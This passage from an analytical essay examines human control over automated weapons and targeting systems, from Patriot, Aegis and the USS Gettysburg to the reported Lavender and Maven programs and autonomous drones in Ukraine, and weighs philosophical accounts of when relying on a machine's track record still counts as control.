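Ding (2024), writing in the *Texas National Security Review*, objects to explaining either this accident or the Patriot shootdowns mainly by what the crews did. He accepts that human error played a part but argues that choices senior officials and contractors had made about the software were central to the risk. The two accounts are compatible, because software can hold the right altitude and still make it easy for a frightened person to misread whether it is rising or falling.

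The crew of the *Vincennes* made the decision themselves rather than deferring to a machine. This was human control if control only requires that people decide, but not if it requires that they decide on accurate information, which the crew did not do even though that information was on board.

### How the Army ran Patriot and the Navy ran Aegis

Patriot and Aegis have similar capabilities, and Kahn and colleagues match their modes one by one. In both systems, operators can identify every track by hand, let the software identify tracks but approve each shot themselves, or let the software fire unless someone stops it. The main differences lay in how the two services used the systems.

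The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because crews have very little time to respond to ballistic missiles. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors help identify a track, and they can identify it manually even when the system is set to run automatically. Navy commanders can also switch on separate sets of rules for sending IFF queries, identifying tracks and removing clutter. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, with few points where an operator could influence the outcome. He says a contractor's engineer told him this was because the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would have been few friendly aircraft to hit.

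The Navy also taught its crews to doubt their equipment. A 1991 training manual warned that IFF might well be malfunctioning and told crews to get as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that did not reply. But if time was short and no correct reply came, they must assume that the contact was an enemy. Crews can therefore end up doing the same thing when time is short, whether or not they trust their equipment.

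Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's rules favoured the system's decisions while the Navy's favoured people's, and that neither approach eliminated disasters. A few accidents aren't enough to establish which is safer, especially when a ship at sea and a Patriot battery in the desert face different threats. But the comparison does show that a force can change how much its operators decide without changing the weapon much. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado was using semi-automatic mode, which left the decision to them, but they had already been trained in how to make it. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

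### Bode and Watts on 28 air-defence systems

Bode and Watts catalogued automated and autonomous features in 28 air-defence systems from around the world. They also examined four systems involved in disasters, which included the Patriot incidents, Iran Air 655, and the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020. They conclude that as militaries gave machines more tasks, operators changed from active controllers into passive supervisors with "minimal but impossibly complex roles".

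Bode and Watts argue that decades of using air defence systems have quietly led governments to accept a very small human role, and that this may weaken any future treaty. At least 89 states operate such systems. Their argument challenges a common view among campaigners and diplomats that air defence is the harmless kind of autonomy. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, for instance, has set weapons like Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome apart because they work within tight limits, mostly target munitions and let people override them.

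Some accounts of human control require that operators be able to scrutinise the machine's choice, in addition to the usual conditions, such as understanding the weapon and the situation. The crew that fired on the Tornado had very little ability to do any of this. Their training did not cover the tests that had revealed misclassification, their communications equipment was still in transit, and they had only a minute to decide.

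The study explains how control fails better than it shows how often it fails. Bode and Watts chose their four cases because something had gone terribly wrong, and a catalogue of features doesn't show what operators did in the many engagements that ended well or that somebody called off. A small role for the operator also isn't always too small, since people may have made all the useful decisions about a gun that shoots down shells before they switch it on.

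### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The crew of one jet ejected just before a missile destroyed it. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The Navy released its investigation a year later.

The *Gettysburg* carries Aegis, but the jets appeared on its screens as "unknown" contacts, and its crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The mistake was plausible that night because Houthi forces in Yemen had just fired drones and cruise missiles at the ships. The jets appeared as unknown partly because the ship's IFF was faulty and had failed repeatedly during the deployment. Link 16, the data network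 through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also worked badly for weeks and had been down for about three hours that evening.

The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had taken over while the jets were on their way back and didn't know about the IFF fault. The investigators found a form of misplaced reliance in the crew's assumption that IFF and Link 16 were working properly. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes them calling this "expectation and false belief".

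But the equipment had a bad record that the people on watch had not heard about, so a good record did not produce that belief. The captain decided to shoot, and the investigators called the decision wrong given all the information available to him, as TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports. The published findings don't mention anyone deferring to an automated "hostile" label. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning people on the cruiser did not step in firmly enough to prevent a mistake. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. The Navy redacted many of the conclusions, so the full report may contain more about reliance, but the public version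 gives no reason to describe this as another Patriot case.

The investigators found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They also thought the admiral in charge should have stopped the *Gettysburg* from firing at the second jet. Somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Marine Corps Times reports that the strike group's battle watch captain still gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

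## How organisations turn measured accuracy into standing permission

Habit led the sergeant to stop checking her gun's labels, but an order from her commander could have had the same effect. Suppose he has somebody review 300 of the labels, learns that nearly all were right, and tells every crew that they may skip the camera check from now on. A wary sergeant who takes over the gun the next day then has permission, and probably some pressure, to skip the check too.

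Standing permission covers every later engagement until somebody withdraws it. The most detailed public account concerns Lavender, a program that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza to pick out people to kill. Lavender was a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. The account comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, and the army denies much of it.

### How the army reportedly approved Lavender

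The officers spoke to +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call for the investigation *‘Lavender’* (2024). They said that before Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, the army bombed militants in their homes only if they were senior commanders. For each man, an officer had to cross-check the evidence on him, find out where he lived and establish when he was there, which staff could do for a few dozen names. After the attack, the army decided that any member of Hamas's military wing could be bombed at home, but it didn't know who most of the junior members were.

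Lavender reportedly supplied the names. It rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, based on how closely their data resembled that of known militants. An Israeli intelligence commander's book about such machines mentions signs such as changing phones every few months or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Anyone rated above a threshold became a potential target.

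At first, officers used the ratings only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that 90% were correct. The army then approved the list for general use. Officers no longer had to look at the raw intelligence or find out why the software had marked someone. Four of the six officers said the list reached about 37,000 people.

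A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that it was a man. He and his colleagues had checked more at first, but the system seemed to be right most of the time. "It has proven itself," he said. His own trust and the army's rule both favoured little checking, so it is hard to tell how much he would have checked if the decision had been his alone.

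The officers' accounts don't fully agree on timing. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. But others said the approval came about two weeks in, and one said that tens of thousands of names went into the tracking software a few weeks after that. They may have been describing different units or lists. The order of events is therefore less certain than the practices the officers described from their own work.

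### What 90% of a sample implies for 37,000 people

If the sample was random, its margin of error is easy to estimate. With *n* people in the sample and a share *p* wrongly marked, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If "several hundred" means a sample of 300, and 30 of those were errors, *p* is 0.1 and the margin of error is 3.4 percentage points. The true error rate therefore probably lay between 6.6% and 13.4%.

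| Size of sample | Margin of error | People wrongly marked, out of 37,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±4.2 points | 2,200 to 5,200 |
| 300 | ±3.4 points | 2,400 to 5,000 |
| 500 | ±2.6 points | 2,700 to 4,700 |

The middle estimate is 3,700 people in every row. A bigger sample would have narrowed the range but would not have made the result more reassuring. If the officers are right, the army knew roughly how often Lavender was wrong and approved it anyway.

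These ranges account only for random sampling error, and they assume that the sample resembled the final list, which it may not have. B. said that the army lowered the threshold on days when it ran short of targets, and that the total of 37,000 was a peak that depended on the threshold. When the threshold was low, he said, the machine began to list police officers and civil defence workers. Suppose the list had 15,000 names when staff took the sample, and 90% of them were right. If a lower threshold then added 22,000 names, of which only 70% were right, the list would contain 8,100 errors and its accuracy would be 78%. Officers could still have quoted the 90% from the earlier sample.

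Accuracy could also have fallen with no change to the software. If Lavender was wrong about 3,700 of the 37,000, it had wrongly marked about one in 600 of the other residents of Gaza, which has a population of 2.3 million. That rate is so low that a small change would be enough to double it. One officer pointed out that people in a war constantly change phones, lose them or give them to relatives. If that made one more resident in 600 look like a militant, there would be 7,400 errors and accuracy would fall from 90% to about 82%.

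The measured accuracy also depends on what the reviewers counted as correct. They reportedly checked whether each person was affiliated with Hamas. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a clerk in one of its ministries could be affiliated with it in some sense without being a fighter. An officer who had worked with Lavender's developers said that their training data for "Hamas operatives" included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he didn't consider militants. If the reviewers used an equally loose definition, they would have marked some of the software's mistakes as correct.

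Finally, the 90% figure measured the accuracy of the names Lavender produced, not of the strikes. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerted officers when a targeted man came home, usually at night and to his family. Sometimes he had left the house by the time the bomb hit it. If Lavender was right about 90% of men and the tracking was right 90% of the time (the second figure is invented), only 81% of strikes would reach a militant. Two of the officers said that the army also accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, so even a strike on the right man could kill many civilians.

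### Twenty seconds and a man's voice

Officers checked the sex of each target because Hamas's military wing has no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. The check was quick, since an officer could listen to a recording of the person's voice. But B. said that most of Lavender's errors arose when a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or another man, and checking for a man's voice would not catch those errors. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", and he seems to have been right about these errors.

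Another officer defended the short check. He said there is no time in war to build a case against every target, and a junior militant isn't worth the manpower. Checking 37,000 targets for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, roughly a month's work for one person. Checking each for an hour would take 100 analysts 37 ten-hour days. That is a lot of staff in wartime, but an army could have shortened the list to fit the staff it had.

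Checking less can make sense when errors are rare and delay is dangerous, but neither condition seems to apply here. Lavender was reportedly wrong one time in ten, and a low-ranking man asleep at home is not an immediate threat. One officer called such people "garbage targets" because they mattered little to the fighting.

B. had a better argument. He trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and he noted that everyone there had lost people on 7 October. Angry and grieving officers might well have made more mistakes than Lavender. The investigation gives no error rate for officers working without it, so we can't compare the two. But even if the officers had been wrong twice as often as Lavender, a list of 50 names would have contained ten errors. A more accurate system can kill far more people by mistake if it lets an army attack hundreds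 of times as many targets.

### Pressure for more targets

"They really shouted at us," B. said of the demands for new targets. Another officer recalled adding about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He said that in retrospect it seemed a serious decision, and that such decisions were not made at high levels. According to these accounts, the army had approved Lavender's output in general, without fixing a threshold or a number of targets, so junior officers could enlarge the campaign without asking anyone to recheck the accuracy figure.

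This also limits what a cautious officer can achieve. If she spends an hour checking one name and removes it, she may save a family, but she falls behind, and a colleague can replace the name in seconds by lowering the threshold. The officers said they had no duty to check further, which does not mean they were forbidden to. But with commanders shouting for targets, most people would probably do only what the rules required.

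Other writers also think speed was the priority. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, finds that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy. 4S's *The Algorithmically Accelerated Killing Machine* notes that the military's spokesman, Daniel Hagari, publicly acknowledged an emphasis on damage over accuracy, though he was speaking about the bombing as a whole and not about Lavender.

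### What the Israeli military denies

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the *Guardian* that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether a person is one. It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Commanders must also weigh the military advantage of each attack against the expected harm to civilians. The IDF rejected any claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

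Some of this is compatible with what the officers said, since an army can have a directive that requires an independent examination while its staff spend 20 seconds on one. But the accounts conflict on whether the army had software that rated people as likely militants, and on this point there is evidence besides the six officers. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system for finding "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and that humans made the final decisions. The footage is strong evidence that Israeli intelligence had built this type of tool by 2021, when he said it was first used. It doesn't confirm the sample, the 20 seconds or the 37,000 names.

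Those details depend on the officers' testimony. They had first-hand experience and several agreed with each other, but readers can't know who they are or why they spoke. RUSI notes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the IDF gives access to its systems. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law site Opinio Juris, observes that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The IDF does dispute how much of the work people did.

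### How fast American forces chose targets in Iran

American officials have been much more open about using AI to find targets in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Their main tool was the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the system combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on a single map. Computer-vision models put yellow boxes around possible targets. A user can select one, compare the available aircraft and weapons, and order the strike from the same screen.

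According to CSIS, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. The pace then fell. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days, or 500 a day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The analyst AFP quoted as saying "as many as 1,000" a day was therefore describing the peak rather than a typical day.

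Officials insisted that people remained in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said in March that a human always makes the final decision on what to strike and when. His spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said that AI did the initial screening so that analysts could concentrate on verification, according to a news report carried by Jewish World Review. Pentagon policy still requires humans to select all targets (Defense One, 2026). These statements establish what the rules were, but not how long a typical review took or how often a reviewer rejected a target. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) also found it unclear how far the forces in Iran relied on Maven.

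The pace alone doesn't prove that reviews were superficial. Reviewing 1,000 targets for 30 minutes each takes 500 hours, which 50 people could finish in one ten-hour shift, and the American armed forces could easily spare 50 people. Some of the first day's targets may also have come from war plans that lawyers and commanders had already reviewed. To judge Cooper's claim, we would need to know how many people reviewed targets and whether they had evidence beyond what Maven had selected for them.

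Statements by Maven's supporters suggest that there were few people for each target. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq War targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. An opinion piece from the Kurdish outlet Rudaw reports that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said picking 1,000 targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, while one person did the equivalent in two weeks in the Iran war. If this manufacturer's claim about its own product is true, the work on each target fell from at least 50 hours to about ten minutes, assuming that the one person worked 12 hours a day.

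Much of the saved time may have been drudgery. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. But 3% of 50 hours is an hour and a half, so if Sankar and Cukor are both roughly right, the time for thinking about each target has shrunk by a factor of nine or more, even if the software now does all the collecting. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". That may be true, but its figures are for speed and staffing, and an army could improve both while its analysts missed more errors.

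### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military base. According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by US Central Command found that American intelligence maps did not show that the building had long since become a school, and that it had been put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told *The New York Times* in March that the cause was probably human error, not new technology. Klare wrote in May that AI's part in the strike was unclear and that the most likely cause was a failure to update the maps.

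Defense One takes the strike as a sign that Maven lets targeting run faster than people can validate its steps. That claim goes beyond the evidence available in the spring, since officers working from paper files have also bombed buildings because of old maps. The case does show why the kind of review matters as well as its length. A reviewer who spent an hour comparing the target with the outdated map would have found that everything matched, while a recent photograph of children in the yard might have revealed the mistake in ten seconds.

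Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that approval could become "a mere formality" because people rely on the machine's output. Nobody has shown that this happened at Minab, and it would be difficult to show from outside because the log entry is the same however carefully the operator reviewed the decision.

### Drones that finish the attack themselves

With Lavender and Maven, according to the officers and officials, a person at least nominally approved the targets. With some drones, nobody can do so after launch. AFP reports that analysts have noted autonomous weapons in Ukraine and in American attacks on Iran. But with most of the drones in Ukraine that use AI, a pilot still selects the target and the software only steers the last stretch. Russia's Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood, works this way. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem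 for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published in April 2026, explains that it follows a moving shape that stands out from the background, without recognising what the shape is. If jamming cuts the radio link, it continues the attack.

Ukraine has made formal tests part of buying such guidance. První zprávy's *Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok. Pilot už nevede dron k cíli* (2026), a Czech report from September, describes trials that the government's defence-technology cluster Brave1 ran with seven manufacturers. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving ground target from more than 500 metres away and finish the attack without further help from the pilot. Six manufacturers passed, and Brave1 recommended their systems for purchase.

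Here too, a test result leads to approval for general use, but the approval is narrower than the one reported for Lavender. Brave1 says an operator still decides when to activate the autonomous mode. The trials measured whether a drone could hit a target that someone had given it, so a pass is good evidence for that use but not for letting the drone find its own targets. A drone that is excellent at hitting vehicles may still be unable to tell an army truck from a civilian van.

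### The V2U loses its modem

Russia's V2U drone seems to have lost the link that let operators take control in flight. When Ukrainian military intelligence first described the drone in June 2025, the Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) added the caution "if these reports are true". According to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, operators could still fly it manually through a Ukrainian mobile-phone network. CSIS reports that drones intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for such a link, while those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication.

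The missing modem is physical evidence, and it matters more than any description of the software because nobody can call off a drone that has no receiver. The drone also carried a small Nvidia computer that could run image recognition. CSIS concludes from this and from the drone's behaviour that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. The analysis relies heavily on Ukrainian specialists, who have the wreckage but whose country is a party to the war. Calibre Defence found it unclear what Russian engineers had trained the drone to engage.

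CSIS also describes a May 2025 attack, which it presents as autonomous target selection. Seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. But V2Us captured in the next two months still had modems, so a pilot could have redirected at least some of the seven. The later drones are better evidence that no pilot was steering.

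Removing the drone's modem gives standing permission in hardware. Whoever ordered it decided for every future crew that no one could stop an attack after launch, however wary the crew might be. They need not have been impressed by the drone's record. Jamming had made the radio link unreliable, and Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, notes that drone pilots had become prime targets. A force under that pressure may remove the operator even if the software proves mediocre in tests.

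### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Molniya drone flew towards a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian officers and experts interviewed by Kramer for *The New York Times* said that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station, and that near the end it chose its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks.

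The deaths are well documented, but the drone's autonomy is somewhat less so. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drone was one of about six, none of which was sending radio signals, and that drones of this type had cameras but no antennas. Ukrainian investigators said they had read unencrypted terrain images and target categories from the computer of the drone that hit the city. The newspaper's reporters saw two other drones from the same series of attacks and photographed a computer module in each. Nvidia confirmed the model from the pictures. Neither the reporters nor Nvidia independently confirmed what the software had been doing in the drone that killed three people.

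The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around a building on the way to its target. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind. The software doesn't seem to have mistaken people for propane tanks. People had chosen to send the drone to a civilian gas station, so a perfectly reliable one might have killed just as many. But anyone watching through a working video link could perhaps have seen the wall, or the student running.

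### Drones that send nothing back

A Ukrainian manufacturer says its drones killed people autonomously in 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarises a *New Scientist* report that ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that two Russian soldiers died. The company's owner, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said the operators had no connection to the drones and could see no video, according to AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. He also said the company had not repeated the trial.

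This is a manufacturer's account of its own product, and it is harder to check because the drones sent back no video. The figure of two soldiers killed must therefore come from another source. The lack of video also makes the trial nearly useless as a test of how well the drones choose targets, since the people who launched them would not have seen whether they passed over a farmer or killed one.

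Cutting the link therefore removes evidence as well as the chance to intervene, and most of the drones' errors may never reach the unit's records. Yet AI use on such drones may be spreading quickly. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence ministry adviser, said in July that Russia had begun using AI on ordinary Molniyas along the whole front, according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). He said Ukraine was shooting down 30,000 Molniyas a month but did not say how many chose their own targets.

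In Russian-occupied Crimea, Ukraine is running its own tests of systems that select targets independently, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. Meduza notes that there were no reports of deaths from them by late August. If those drones don't send back pictures either, the people who launch them may not know whether they have killed anyone.

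## Whether relying on a good record counts as control

The Israeli officer known as B. hardly checked Lavender's names because, he said, the system had proven itself. The sergeant could say the same of her gun after 200 correct labels. Both have a possibly good reason to trust a machine. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether a person who acts on that reason is still in control.

The simplest argument that the sergeant was in control has four steps:

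1. A person controls a weapon if she can stop it and has good grounds for expecting it to do what she intends.
2. A long run of correct engagements gives her good grounds.
3. The sergeant had a hold key and a long run of correct engagements.
4. So she controlled the gun, even when it fired at the air ambulance.

The second step is true only in conditions that the record covers, and the first step is weaker. A bus passenger can pull the emergency handle and has good reason to expect an experienced driver to reach the station, but she doesn't control the bus. Control must require more than the ability to intervene and good reason to expect a result, and there are several proposals for what else it requires.

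### Predicting a weapon and understanding it

In *"Trust but Verify": The Difficulty of Trusting Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), Heather Roff and the philosopher David Danks distinguish trust that depends on predicting what something will do from trust that depends on understanding why someone acts. In the Electrochemical Society's *Finding Trust and Understanding in Autonomous Technologies*, Danks says he trusts his computer because he knows how it will function, including when it will break down, but he trusts his wife because he understands her beliefs, values and personality.

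Roff and Danks distinguish "thin" from "thick" trust in the slides for a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*. Soldiers need only thin trust in their equipment, which just has to be predictable and reliable. They need thick trust in each other, because battles change quickly and training can't cover every situation. An autonomous weapon that adapts to its surroundings fits neither case. It may do something new even in a familiar setting, and it has no human beliefs or desires that could help soldiers understand it. They conclude that more autonomy means less trust, at least for weapons of the near future, and suggest giving each weapon a specialist handler, as armies do with animals.

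This is doubtful as a prediction of how soldiers will feel, since people in the missile experiment deferred to a robot with no record. It is more convincing as a claim about how much trust such a weapon deserves, and it applies mainly to machines that make their own plans. The sergeant's gun only sorts objects, so thin trust in it is reasonable by day, when the drones come from the sea. At dusk she needs to know why it labels things as it does, but the explanation is mechanical, so she wouldn't have to think of the gun as a comrade.

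Neither kind of trust amounts to control, however. Danks may understand his wife very well, but he doesn't control her. The legal scholar Tim McFarland points out in *Reconciling Trust and Control* that AI developers talk about trust, which accepts some uncertainty about what a system will do, while lawyers usually ask whether responsible operators can reliably guide it. Well-calibrated trust can still help an operator control a gun, because she knows when to check it.

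### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions for control, tracking and tracing. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. In war, that process can include a weapon, its screen and its operator.

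Tracking means that the whole process responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. The test comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Suppose rain stops play in the Wimbledon final, and a television channel shows last year's final instead. A fan sees Roger Federer win match point, takes it for the live match and switches off the television. Federer then wins the real match too. The fan's belief that Federer is champion is true and well founded, but it isn't knowledge, because the fan would have believed it even if Federer had lost.

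The sergeant was in the fan's position long before the air ambulance arrived. Once she stopped checking, she let the gun fire at everything it labelled hostile. The 150th object was a drone, so nothing went wrong, but she would also have let the gun fire at a mislabelled helicopter. By this test, if she lacked control when the gun was wrong in the 201st engagement, she also lacked it in the 150th.

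The gun might still have tracked human reasons by itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system can be under control without following its operator's reasons, as long as it follows those of other people in the chain, such as designers or lawmakers. A gun that could tell helicopters from drones in any light might meet this condition even with no operator at the key.

The sergeant's gun couldn't do that, and its record didn't reveal the weakness. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed excellent at telling wolves from huskies but was only detecting snow in the background, so it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. Tracking concerns what a system would do even in cases that may never have come up, so a run of successes is good evidence of it only if the run included awkward cases. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also leave open how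 reliable a system must be, and say that people may have to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. Much of the dispute therefore remains, because two people can agree on the tracking condition and still disagree about whether 99.5% is enough.

### Tracing

Tracing requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who is in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold that person to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In that case, nobody meets the condition. A good record makes this split more likely, because the commander sees the successes while the engineer knows which aircraft were missing from the tests.

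A person can also be responsible because of something they did earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Perhaps the sergeant is responsible in the same way for having stopped looking at the camera. The comparison is a little unfair to her, because people decide to drink and know what alcohol does, whereas attention usually fades without any decision. The comparison fits her commander better if he knew how operators behave after weeks of correct labels and still left her to supervise the gun alone.

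Airline pilots offer a more encouraging comparison. In a split-second emergency they normally defer to the collision-avoidance system, which they have no time to assess. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that pilots must check beforehand, or have others check, that the system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make such checks possible. A weapon's operator can therefore defer to it in the last seconds if somebody has already asked the right questions, such as whether anybody had tested the sergeant's gun on helicopters.

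A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this because they regard control as necessary but not sufficient for the proper use of a weapon.

### Three roles for the person

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) start from three roles that the person is meant to fill. The "fail-safe actor" prevents a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians or causing them excessive harm. The "accountability attractor" is someone a court can justly hold responsible for a crime. The "moral agency enactor" ensures that a human, not an artefact, makes decisions about people's lives.

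An operator who approves out of habit fails in the first role. Amoroso and Tamburrini think the role is necessary even if a weapon outperforms people on average, because machines make different mistakes. In tests designed to fool them, image classifiers have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors an attentive person would be unlikely to make. A good weapon and an attentive person could therefore do better together than either alone, but a good record tends to make the person less attentive.

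The third role is more contentious. The philosopher Susanne Burri, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, sees nothing disrespectful in a robot attacking an enemy combatant, just as a lion isn't inconsiderate for hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that this reduces a decision about someone's life to checking whether the target is legitimate. If they are right, B. failed in this role even when the man on the list was a militant, because B. hardly decided anything. The role matters much less for a gun that shoots at unmanned drones, unless it fires at something with people inside.

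Their scheme uses a slightly modified version of Sharkey's five levels of control. By default, a person must choose the target, either unaided (level 1) or from a program's suggestions (level 2). States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses, depending on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. *Filling the Empty Box*, an earlier and shorter version, allows control by veto alone (level 4) for purely defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome. The 2021 article narrows this exception to defence against objects rather than people, and its sample rule also requires a "sufficiently structured" setting.

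The sergeant's gun is defensive and meant for drones, but air ambulances and friendly flights use the same sky, so the setting is hardly structured. Her veto would probably not be enough under this scheme. Two months of correct labels wouldn't change that, because a good record is not among the suggested grounds for an exception. That exclusion seems right for her record but too strict as a general rule. Tests with harmless aircraft at every hour would show a lot about how predictable the gun is, and Amoroso and Tamburrini treat unpredictability as a reason for more control. States could reasonably require such tests before they agree to an exception.

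Stricter levels of control can let real drones through when time is short, and they guarantee little by themselves, as B.'s formal approval of his targets shows. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore also call for training and for systems that can explain their suggestions.

Armed forces have sometimes insisted on more human control without a treaty requiring it. An early version of Britain's Brimstone missile could only search an area and pick its own targets. This did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let people select the target with a laser.

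### Control by the commander who switches the gun on

The case for relying on a record is much stronger when the commander relies on it. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition, under which a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not happen without that order. A record can be good evidence that the order works. Suppose the sergeant's commander runs the gun only by day, points it out to sea and keeps all other aircraft away. The 200 labels then support his confidence, and he can fairly claim to control the gun even if nobody looks at the camera.

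The difficulty is judging whether a situation is "relevantly similar". Amoroso and Tamburrini object that in a crowded and changing battle, a commander can't be confident that the situation still matches the one he planned for, so they reject the Dutch government's view that control at the planning stage is enough. Their objection is strong for a weapon that searches a city for hours, but weaker for the gun, which covers a closed patch of sky for nine seconds at a time.

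The commander and the sergeant could cite the same 200 labels. The commander would use them to decide where the gun may fire, and would have to think about what they don't cover. The sergeant, however, used them instead of finding out what was in front of her.

### The comparison with soldiers

Commanders have always relied on other people's track records. An officer believes a scout who has been right before, acts on reports from an analyst with a good reputation, and calls for fire from a battery that usually hits. Few people would say the officer has lost control by not repeating their work. If a weapon's record is just as good, it seems arbitrary to object when the officer relies on that too.

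Autonomous weapons might also obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested this early in the debate, reasoning that such weapons feel no fear or anger and could follow more cautious rules for opening fire. If he is right, requiring human checks could lead to more civilian deaths. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that Arkin made his claim conditional on solving "daunting problems", such as building machines that recognise targets better than people can. Machine vision has improved greatly since he wrote, so his argument is stronger now.

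The comparison with ordinary weapons is weaker than it seems, because an artillery battery's record concerns where its shells land after someone else has chosen the targets. An autonomous weapon also needs a good record of choosing targets.

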